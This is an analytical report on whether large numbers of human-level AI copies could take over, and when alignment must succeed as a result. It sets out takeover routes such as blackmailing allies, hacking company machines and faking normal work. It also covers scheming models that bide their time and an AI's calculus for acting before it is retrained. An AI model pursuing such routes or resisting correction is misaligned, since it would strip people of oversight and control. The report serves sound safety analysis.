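# If human-level AI could take over: what follows for when alignment must succeed

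## The claim about human-level AI and why it bears on timing

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting power over what happens on Earth, so that people can no longer stop or correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems of ordinary human ability could take over if enough of them ran at once. Much of the writing on the subject assumes that only a superintelligence could do this, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what the people responsible for it intend. If Karnofsky is right, alignment methods have to work before superintelligence exists.

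### Terms

Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can do from a computer, about as well as that person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky describes it as a remote worker without a body. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that an advanced system will probably be far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others. "Human-level" is therefore a simplification, useful mainly because it lets people count AI systems as if they were workers.

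Training a model produces its weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. The computation used to create the model is training compute, and the computation used to run it is inference compute. Each running instance is a copy, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run more copies without repeating the training. This is also why theft would be serious. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that a state that stole the weights could skip the training run and then retrain the system until the developer's work on its behaviour was gone.

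In this report, "superintelligence" describes what a single system can do, so a group of human-level copies remains human-level AI however large it gets. Nick Bostrom used the word more broadly in his 2014 book of that name, which set the terms of the debate. Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 5*, lists his three forms: a mind that does what a human does but faster, a large group of smaller minds working together, and a mind that can do intellectual work humans can't do in practice. A few hundred million cooperating human-level copies could well qualify as the second form, so Bostrom and Karnofsky differ partly in how they use the word.

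### The older account

In Bostrom's story, the dangerous AI has what he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

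The takeover then happens in phases. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Eventually it does most of that work, its intelligence rises sharply, and it acquires whatever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret, behaving well and escaping human control if necessary, before it acts openly. On this account, human-level ability is a stage the AI passes through before it becomes dangerous, so the deadline for a safety plan is the jump in intelligence.

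Some people doubt that intelligence gives this much power. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. A reader who shares that doubt can reject the whole scenario, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, thought many people had done so. Karnofsky answered that the entire case for extreme concern still holds "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human".

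### The argument from numbers

Creating a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it for a day. A developer with enough chips to train a human-level system therefore already has enough to run a great many copies. Karnofsky put figures on this using Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation such a system would need by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy:

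10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copy-years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. This is a total amount of work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how fast the developer uses it up. Hardware that took a full year to finish the training run could run about 300 million copies at once. Hardware that took a hundred days could run more than a billion, but it would use up the same amount of computation in a hundred days.

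Karnofsky's post says the several hundred million copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats that number as a starting point, because copies that can do skilled work can earn money to rent more hardware and can research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

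These figures are assumptions Karnofsky made in 2022 about a system he placed around 2036. His training figure was about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available by that year, and his running cost was about a tenth of its central estimate. *Counting AGIs*, an attempt to estimate the first population of such systems, projects that a single training run will reach 10^30 FLOP only in the mid-2030s.

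The number of human equivalents a developer could run depends greatly on the assumptions. If running costs rise in step with training compute, at the ratio that held for OpenAI's GPT-3, the developer gets about 8,000. If running costs stay flat while training runs keep growing, a model trained in 2030 gives about 6 billion, using the same benchmark for how much a person thinks and writes. *Counting AGIs* tries several methods and settles on a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, with most of the methods towards the upper end.

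Ryan Greenblatt gives a reason to expect the lower end at first. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, he argues that developers can make a model more capable by letting it do more computation per task, so the first systems to match top experts may be very expensive to run. His rough calculation supposes a developer with $15 million of compute per hour, experts who cost $300 per hour, and AI labour that costs ten times as much. That is enough for 5,000 AI workers, which he multiplies by four to get 20,000 because the AI works around the clock. But he also expects running costs to fall fast, and in reply to a comment he said that the period of scarcity might last three months or less.

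Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Counting AGIs*, thinks by contrast that one training run's worth of chips is usually the wrong yardstick. A company whose AI copies could fill any remote job could outbid every ordinary customer for cloud computing and keep buying until most of the world's compute was running such systems. That seems right for any period longer than a few months, unless a government or the company itself stops the buying.

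Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" with existing models, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate divides the text that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the amount needed to match one person's working day. It covers only tasks that the models could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could run 7 million human-level copies. Still, it suggests that once models reach human level, the available hardware could run millions of copies.

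### From a large population to a takeover

To explain why numbers would be enough, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing quickly, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population, and that AI systems without bodies would be in much the same position.

The usual reply is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky's post grants that this makes a takeover harder. The AI systems would need some base that is safe from shutdown, and he describes several ways to get one. They could persuade, pay or blackmail human allies to rent property and servers for them. They could exploit security holes in a company's systems and fake the signs of ordinary work while using its machines for their own ends. From such a base they could earn money, develop weapons,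 recruit more allies and break into other computer systems. In the case he considers most likely, people do much of the job themselves, because it pays to put AI systems throughout the economy and perhaps in charge of robots and military equipment. (He thinks a world with few copies and plenty of spare computing power would be dangerous too.)

A single human-level system would be a much weaker opponent. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers why no individual human has taken over the world and finds that several of the reasons would also hold back an AI. The AI may lack the skill or the starting resources, rivals will already have taken most of the easy opportunities, and deleting its files is easier than killing a person. Copying removes some of this weakness. A system with copies elsewhere survives the loss of any one of them, and a commenter on the essay adds that with perfectly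 loyal copies, an organisation would not need to work at preventing theft, desertion and revolt, as human armies and firms do.

The numbers argument has two weaknesses, both in the step from the number of AI copies to their power. The first is that the copies might not act together. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many AI systems in many hands wouldn't help if the systems shared goals that differ from ours and were willing to coordinate. That is a large assumption, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he allowed that near-human-level systems might not coordinate very well, might not reliably overcome humans, and might end up cooperating with us a lot.

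The other is how much extra workers add. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace observes that a group gains most on tasks that split into parallel parts, and that larger groups must spend more effort on communication. In the comments, Phil Goetz reported that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If that held for AI systems, 300 million copies would achieve far less than one would expect from their number. Other commenters answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and nobody in the exchange had data that could separate the two explanations. A takeover may also not resemble science. Hacking, earning money and recruiting allies look like work that splits into parallel parts, so diminishing returns in research count against the weapons part of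 Karnofsky's story more than against the rest.

### The inference about timing

The argument about deadlines takes Karnofsky's claim as its first step:

1. Human-level AI systems, running at a large enough scale, could take over if they tried.
2. Such systems will exist before superintelligence does.
3. Nobody can undo a takeover.
4. So whatever is going to prevent a takeover has to work before human-level systems run at that scale.

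Step 1 is the disputed step. The scale needed for a takeover, and so the danger threshold, depends on the AIs' access and on human defences as well as on the number of copies.

Step 2 requires human-level systems to exist in large numbers before superhuman ones arrive, which might not happen even though rising ability passes through the human range first. Greenblatt points out that by the time expert-level labour is abundant, developers may also have some substantially superhuman systems. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid progress, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an already superintelligent system by the end of 2027. If that happened, the new deadline would be only slightly earlier than the old one.

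Step 3 is close to true by definition, because power that people could take back would not be lasting. It could happen without everyone dying. Karnofsky thinks AI systems that had taken over might well leave humans a pleasant life on Earth, since this would require very little of them. People would still have lost the ability to correct the mistake.

The conclusion sets a deadline for preventing a takeover but doesn't specify how to meet it. Alignment could do so, as could good enough defences or a decision not to run so many copies. The four steps also don't show that AI systems would want to take over. Karnofsky deliberately set motives aside and asked only what would happen if the systems tried. On whether present training methods would produce such motives, he told 80,000 Hours that the default course "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously".

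Even if human-level AI could take over, superintelligent AI could still be more dangerous. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* tentatively suggests that the risk rises steeply with ability, even within the upper part of the human range. A safeguard that works against a million competent copies may be useless against one system that can think much further ahead than its guards, so alignment work would have to continue after the earlier deadline was met.

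Four practical questions depend on how much of this claim is true. The first is which forecasts to plan around, since a date for superintelligence is the wrong one if the danger starts sooner. The second is whether developers can rely on iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and correcting faults as they appear. This works only while the faults leave someone able to correct them. Karnofsky would not be very worried if AI spent a decade just below human level, a decade at it and a decade slightly above, because people could adapt as they went, but he fears the transition will take only months or a few years. The third is how much weight to give limits on compute and on the number of copies, which matter more if sheer numbers are a source of danger. The fourth is whether to leave the hard safety research to later AI systems. Karnofsky dislikes this idea but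 thinks it could work, since a large automated workforce might do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months. His condition is that the systems doing the research must not yet be both able and inclined to turn on the people relying on them.

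## When the danger would begin, and how much earlier

If human-level AI systems could take over, the danger begins once enough of them are running in conditions that favour a takeover. The danger threshold is the point at which existing AI systems could take over if they tried. The danger window runs from that point until alignment or defences are good enough to remove the risk. The threshold need not coincide with the release of a new model, and no benchmark shows when it will be reached.

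### A threshold that belongs to a situation

The point at which a takeover becomes possible depends on how able each copy of a model is, how many copies run, what money, machines and weapons they can reach, and how good human defences are. Suppose a developer trains a human-level model and runs 10,000 copies on isolated machines, with monitors that log every action. Two years later, ten million copies of the same model are running, and customers have given many of them bank accounts, company passwords and control of machinery. A takeover has become much easier, even though nobody has trained a better model. A fall in the price of chips also brings the danger closer. So does a theft of the weights, because the thief then decides how many copies run and what they have access to.

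Better defences move the threshold further away again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that by the time the first superintelligent system arrives, somewhat weaker AI systems will already have worked on cybersecurity and on testing the monitors. Competing developers will probably have powerful systems too. Similarly, a population of human-level AI copies that could overwhelm the defences of 2026 might fail against those of 2030, if people use the AI available in the meantime to improve them.

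Such defences are vulnerable because they consist largely of AI. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which humans stay in charge only because AI systems are restricted in what they can do, choose not to seek power, or both. He thinks people may well avoid a situation in which a single superintelligence could conquer the world alone, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems holding it in check. If those systems joined forces against people, or each stopped taking instructions, they would no longer provide that check, so AI labour raises the threshold only while the systems cooperate with people.

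Defences that depend on people also improve slowly. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They ask readers to imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster while people think at the same speed as before, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At that pace, defences that AI can write as software might keep up with the threat, but those that need laws, treaties or new factories would probably fall behind.

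Uneven abilities make the date even harder to estimate. A system doesn't need every human skill to win a contest. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters were probably worse at judging positions, and won because they searched through many more moves. Go programs stronger than any human had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. A takeover would draw on hacking, earning money, persuasion and coordination among copies, and perhaps on memory that lasts from one task to the next. AI systems could have enough of those abilities while still failing at things an ordinary office worker does every day. They could also match people at nearly everything but lack the one ability their plan depends on. So the arrival of human-level AI is only a rough guide to when the danger would begin, which could be earlier or later.

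METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents that these companies run internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. That is a very long way from a takeover. But nobody would describe those models as human-level at everything, so the finding suggests that an AI's access inside a company can matter before its general ability reaches human level.

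The definition of the threshold doesn't specify how good the odds must be before AI systems "could succeed". A population with a one-in-fifty chance could succeed, in a sense, but whether anyone should worry about it depends on whether it would try at those odds.

### Being able to win and choosing to try

According to Carlsmith, an AI system would seek power in this way only if it made plans and stuck to them well enough to carry them out. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes left to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to benefit from breaking into extra computers.

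For the system to try, its best "rogue" option would also have to look better to it than its best option within the rules. According to Carlsmith, this depends on the chance of success, what success would bring, what the system would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it would be if it didn't try. His example is an employee considering whether to hack her company's payment system. She might hold back because the company would probably catch her, because she thinks stealing is wrong, or because she is happy enough with her salary.

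This makes the case for worry weaker for human-level AI than for superintelligence. If a system can take over very easily and in many ways, it hardly needs to consider failure, and it can pick a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Even a slight preference for ruling the world is then enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes a system in this position, and that without this assumption, it takes a lot more argument to get from "power would be useful" to "the system will try to take power". A population of human-level copies would face a real chance of losing, so the case for worrying about them needs that further argument.

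One argument that might fill the gap is that developers often replace and retrain their models. A model whose aims differ from what its developer wants can therefore expect a successor that doesn't share those aims, or training that changes its own. Waiting may improve its chances of taking over, but it may be replaced or retrained before it tries.

A simple comparison shows how this works. Let p₀ be the system's chance of success now, p₁ its chance in a year, and r the probability that the developer replaces or retrains it before then. If the system cares only about its present aims and has nothing to lose by failing, acting now is better when

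p₀ > (1 − r) × p₁

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 30% chance next year, but there is an 80% probability that it will be replaced before then. Waiting gives it a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% chance, so it does better to act now. If the probability of replacement is only 50%, waiting gives it a 15% chance, so it waits.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose the system expects its successor to have related aims, and counts the successor's victory as half as good as its own. In the 80% case this adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12%, which brings the value of waiting to 18%, so the system no longer has a reason to hurry. If it values carrying on as normal at more than a tenth of what a successful takeover would be worth to it, it also won't attempt one with a one-in-ten chance of success. Nobody knows how much training would change the aims of such a system, or how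 much the system would mind. Early systems might not reason this carefully. Some might act too soon because they overrate their chances, and others might wait when their own aims would favour acting.

If alignment is hard for AI systems as well as for people, a human-level system may also have reason to fear a stronger successor. It would then want to stop AI development as soon as it could, so the takeover would come from systems only just able to carry one out. But it might instead reason, as AI companies do now, that a competitor will build the successor anyway.

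Acting early also has disadvantages for an AI that wants power. Carlsmith's earlier *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model can act just like a well-behaved one until an obvious opportunity arrives. Acting sooner is considerably harder, because the model has to do forbidden things and get away with them while people still control it. But waiting is risky too, because a model that does honest safety work in the meantime may be helping people build the defences that will later stop it.

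A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* raises a more general objection. If living among powerful agents with different values gave everyone a reason to attempt a violent takeover, history should contain far more attempts than it does. People who don't share each other's values mostly leave each other alone. Human-level AI systems could likewise trade, negotiate, ask for legal rights or argue openly for what they want, at much less risk to themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because people can't run as a million copies and don't expect their employers to rewrite their values. It is still a good reason to consider an attempt in any one year well below certain. It doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on what would happen if the systems tried to take over.

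So the incentive to act early makes the danger begin more gradually. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon might attempt a takeover at poor odds, while one that expects to last would wait for good odds. Most attempts at poor odds would fail, but if enough systems are in that position, the chance that one of them succeeds could become serious well before any single system is likely to succeed.

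### How takeoff speed changes the dates

Takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and it may last weeks or many years. If human-level AI could take over, a plan that assumes the danger starts with superintelligence would be late by the length of takeoff.

An illustration makes this clearer. Assume that the danger threshold falls on the day human-level AI arrives, and that from then until superintelligence there is a constant 4% chance of takeover per year. The 4% is invented and has no evidence behind it. The cumulative risk over a passage of T years is

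1 − 0.96^T

The total risk is about 2% if AI takes six months to go from human level to superintelligence, and about 11.5% if it takes three years. The slower the takeoff, the more risk someone misses by planning only for superintelligence. A slower takeoff also means that the human-level premise moves up the date by which alignment must succeed by more.

The threshold could also come later than the first human-level system, because it takes time to run more copies and give them access to things. If it comes a year later, superintelligence arrives first in the six-month case, and the danger from human-level AI never begins. In the three-year case, two years of that danger remain, with a cumulative risk of about 8%.

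The assumption that the yearly risk stays constant matters a great deal over longer periods. At 4% a year, the cumulative risk over ten years would be about 34%. Karnofsky is relatively calm about a decade at human level, which implies that he expects the yearly risk to fall. If it started at 4% and halved every year, the total would be about 7% after three years and would never reach 8%. If instead the number of AI copies grew faster than defences improved, the yearly risk would rise, and a long period at human level would be more dangerous than the constant rate suggests. Whether a slow takeoff is good news therefore depends on whether the yearly risk falls or rises.

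Slow takeoff also gives people more time to prepare for superintelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20% risk of takeover if people have had six months to prepare and a 10% risk if they have had three years. With the 4% yearly risk added, the total is nearly the same in both cases, about 22% in the fast one and 20% in the slow one, but only about a tenth of the risk comes before superintelligence in the fast case, compared with more than half in the slow case. A planner who accepted these numbers would put most of the effort into preparing for superintelligence in the fast case, and would divide it about equally between superintelligence and the period before it in the slow case.

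### What forecasters expect

Most of the prominent forecasts from late 2026 are about superintelligence or the automation of AI research. Few are about human-level AI itself, so their definitions need attention.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave several estimates in November. He gave some in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) and others in the Hinton Lectures, a public series. Later that month, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo is an author at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

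| Forecaster | Event | Assumption about pace | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | Developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Allows for some slowing | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, no date attached | Fastest and easiest route | About a coin flip |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | None stated | Slightly more likely than not |
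| Kokotajlo | Rapid software-driven jump in AI ability within three years | None stated | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Rapid software-driven jump in AI ability within three years | None stated | 10–20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | None stated | Median of 2040 |

Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. In his lectures, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. A president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano said any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model behind it and no set of past cases to compare with. Dividing his 10% by his one in three would not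 give the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives, because only the one in three is conditional on developers not slowing down.

These estimates are alarming, and many people in the field respect Christiano's views, but the estimates don't by themselves support the claim about human-level AI. Christiano worries that AI will increasingly automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to systems far better than people, and that those systems will be uncontrollable. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that a hundred million copies of an AI with only human ability would fail to take over. If anything, his short-term scenario makes the human-level premise less important for planning, since it would bring the deadline for alignment forward by a few months at most.

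Christiano's record gives some reason to take the speed seriously. In a commentary on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes him as saying that his most obvious forecasting error has been to expect slower progress than occurred. That counts against assuming that his present estimates must be too high, though it doesn't show that progress will keep exceeding expectations.

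Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each generation of systems uses those resources more efficiently to build a better one, until this loop has produced something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this will happen. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot, and that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear fairly quickly.

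Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge. But the gap matters for when alignment has to work. If Kokotajlo is right, AI passes through the human range quickly, and a plan to have alignment working by superintelligence is only slightly late. In the case Erdil considers more likely, AI systems could spend years close to human level while their numbers and access grow. People who expect slow progress therefore have the stronger reason to care whether human-level AI could take over. Many of them will find this odd, since expecting slow progress is usually a reason to worry less. They may still expect the whole sequence to happen later, as Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation suggests he does.

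The Long Game, a national security podcast, quotes Patel as predicting that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Such AI would exceed human-level AI as defined here but could still fall short of superintelligence. If he is right, systems that match ordinary skilled workers should exist before 2030, and AI could also reach the threshold before then.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

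The length of takeoff depends partly on how much AI accelerates AI research, and until recently outsiders had to rely on AI companies' own statements about this. METR examined the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk published the results on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff.

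They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their caveat that they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

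METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI use accounts for about 80% of it, though it attached a lot of uncertainty to that number, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. The AI was still mostly assisting human researchers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

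Staff estimated their own gains to be much larger. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because making individuals faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

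There are several reasons to be careful with the doubling. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, since the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

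METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Christiano said the reporting on Anthropic's pace had changed his views the most in the preceding few days.

Suppose takeoff would have lasted three years at the old pace, with the invented 4% yearly risk. At twice that pace, it would last eighteen months, and the cumulative risk before superintelligence would fall from 11.5% to about 6%. Across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the risk would be between 9% and 4%. This reduction isn't reassuring, because people would also have half as much time to prepare for superintelligence if the pace doubled. A steady doubling is also much weaker than the feedback loop Erdil and Kokotajlo debate, in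 which each gain in speed produces another. METR thought there was a significant risk of such a loop but had not observed one.

### Reasons to expect a later threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument for a slow and manageable course in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Someone has to turn new methods into products, and then people, companies and laws have to change before the products are widely used. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations want proof of reliability before they hand over decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the worry should be power, which intelligence alone does not confer. People can withhold power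 by familiar means, such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes.

If this is right, AI could reach human-level ability long before it has as much access as people do. The threshold might then come many years after the first human-level system, which would leave time for defences to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting and persuasion. That doubt is a bigger problem for Bostrom's scenario than for Karnofsky's, because Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of copies, not on any single copy being better than a person.

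The main reply is that AI companies can run their own models internally as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that companies already gain a good deal from this. Copies working inside a developer are close to the code and chips that a rogue population would need first. Copies that break into other systems would not wait for permission either. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that breaking into organisations still run largely by people yields less power than breaking into automated ones. The disagreement is then about how much power a population of copies could gain from inside a few companies, and neither side has much evidence.

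However, if the world takes twenty years to absorb human-level AI, and superintelligence is also slow to arrive, the period of danger could be long once the threshold is reached. The sceptics would answer that their fail-safes will be in place by then. They may be, but the safety of the slow scenario would then depend on whether those defences work against large numbers of human-level systems, which is the problem the human-level premise raises.

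Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of copies at work soon after 2036, but it is not obvious that anyone could put so many new workers to use in a year or two. A manager who received a million extra staff would have to divide up the work, set up a hierarchy and stop them from getting in each other's way. Inventions have to be designed, manufactured, tested and approved by regulators before they earn anything from customers, and a new drug can take more than a decade. Copies that are idle or badly organised would earn little money and gain little control of machinery, so the threshold would come later than the number of copies suggests, probably by a few years.

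This doubt seems partly right, but the rest of it has fairly good answers. AI systems could manage other AI systems, and companies will have had years of practice with weaker ones. Work in software and finance pays much sooner than work in medicine, and a company with valuable inventions can borrow against them before it sells a product. AIs trying to take over would not need regulatory approval for anything. They might not need hundreds of millions of copies either, so most of the danger may remain even if that many copies would be unmanageable.

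Rivalry between states could make the threshold arrive later or earlier. Competition for chips, energy and skilled people could delay human-level AI, and so could sabotage by a rival that feared losing the race. But governments that regard AI as a matter of national survival would also put it to military use early, in drones and surveillance for example, and might accept less testing in order to catch up. They would have reason to move the research to hardened sites with their own power supply and very few outside visitors. In doing so, they might build the base that Karnofsky's copies would need, and the threshold could then arrive earlier than one would forecast from commercial adoption.

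## What alignment would have to achieve by then

The demand that alignment "must succeed by then" could mean that AI systems stay out of a takeover, or that they would make good rulers. Developers might manage the first, easier task in a few years and need decades for the second, so a deadline, whether 2028 or 2045, is of little use until someone specifies which task must be finished by then.

### Four standards

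The possible demands form a rough ladder:

- Non-participation: the system does not take part in a takeover, even when it has a real chance of success.
- Honest research: it also does honest, careful work on AI safety.
- Safety under growth: it stays safe as its abilities rise far above those of people.
- Lasting trust: people could give it permanent power without coming to regret it.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay in his series, Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Non-participation would have to exclude this conduct, which might include resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or abilities, tampering with its own training, escaping from the machines it runs on, or helping other AIs do these things. Many AIs with different goals could go rogue separately, keep competing with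 each other, and still leave people with no power. Carlsmith compares this to the way humans came to dominate the planet without any one group planning it. This partly answers the objection that human-level copies might fail to coordinate, though uncoordinated systems would presumably be easier to stop one at a time.

Honest research corresponds to what Carlsmith calls transition benefits, meaning help with getting safely through the arrival of advanced AI. This includes making the next generation of systems safe, or telling people truthfully that nobody knows how to. He thinks this help is important enough that he sees a case for first trying to get it safely from AIs closer to human level.

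Carlsmith doesn't ask for the upper two standards. "Safety at all scales" would mean knowing how to move safely to the most powerful AI anyone could build, and he thinks people should get help from weaker systems before trying to solve that. "Complete alignment" would mean building AIs that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. The traditional argument for it is that nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, so even a small error in its goals would ruin the future. He doubts several parts of this argument, and it is even weaker for human-level systems, because developers can restrict their access, monitor them and delete them.

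Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things researchers mean by "alignment": doing the assigned task reliably, not worsening harmful social trends, and not pursuing outcomes that people would reject. The third concerns takeover. They argue that work on one can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements improves its reliability, but it may also make a badly motivated model better at scheming. They accept that some measures, such as filtering the training data, serve several aims at once, and they leave the question of how often the aims conflict in practice to future experiments.

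The conflict matters for the ladder because honest research needs competence as well as good motives. A system too unreliable to finish a research project is also too unreliable to carry out most takeover plans. Training it until it can do the research removes that protection, so developers need better evidence about its motives at the same time.

### Which standards are due early

If human-level AI could take over, non-participation has to hold across the world's AI systems by the time AI reaches the danger threshold. Carlsmith points out that one developer might align its own models and still be too late, because a rogue AI is already loose or because less careful developers hold more of the power. Not every copy has to be loyal, though, as long as the disloyal ones could not win against everyone else. If nine-tenths of all copies stay on people's side, they can help find and stop the rest.

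Only developers who plan to leave safety work to AI need it to do honest research by the same time. Even a system that never joined a takeover might hold back its effort or report that a flawed method works, and people would then rely on its results to build a more dangerous successor. A developer that used human-level AI only to answer customers' questions could do without honest research for a while.

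Safety under growth becomes urgent when abilities rise well above the human level. That leaves years to achieve it if takeoff is slow, but only months if takeoff is fast.

People can decide when, or whether, to hand over permanent power to AI, so no technical event sets the date by which lasting trust is needed. They could also drift into handing it over. Carlsmith describes a range of cases, from an AI that escapes from a locked-down laboratory to one that goes rogue after people have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies. The more power people have given away, the more an AI could expect to gain by rebelling, and the harder non-participation is to secure. A government that put AI in command of its armed forces would need an AI that came close to meriting lasting trust, even if the government had tested it only for non-participation.

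### Why the early standard may be easier

Karnofsky explains the difficulty of testing advanced AI with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, knowing that some candidates are manipulative. Testing human-level AI is more like an adult hiring other adults. A clever fraud may still get the job, but the employer can read the accounts and understand most of the work.

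His Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives four reasons why a system might pass a safety test and still be dangerous. One, which he calls the first contact problem, is that nobody has experience with AIs vastly more capable than humans. This problem mostly goes away at human level. Another, the "lab mice" problem, is that today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers want to study. It shrinks as models approach human level, and researchers have already got models to blackmail, deceive and cheat in experiments.

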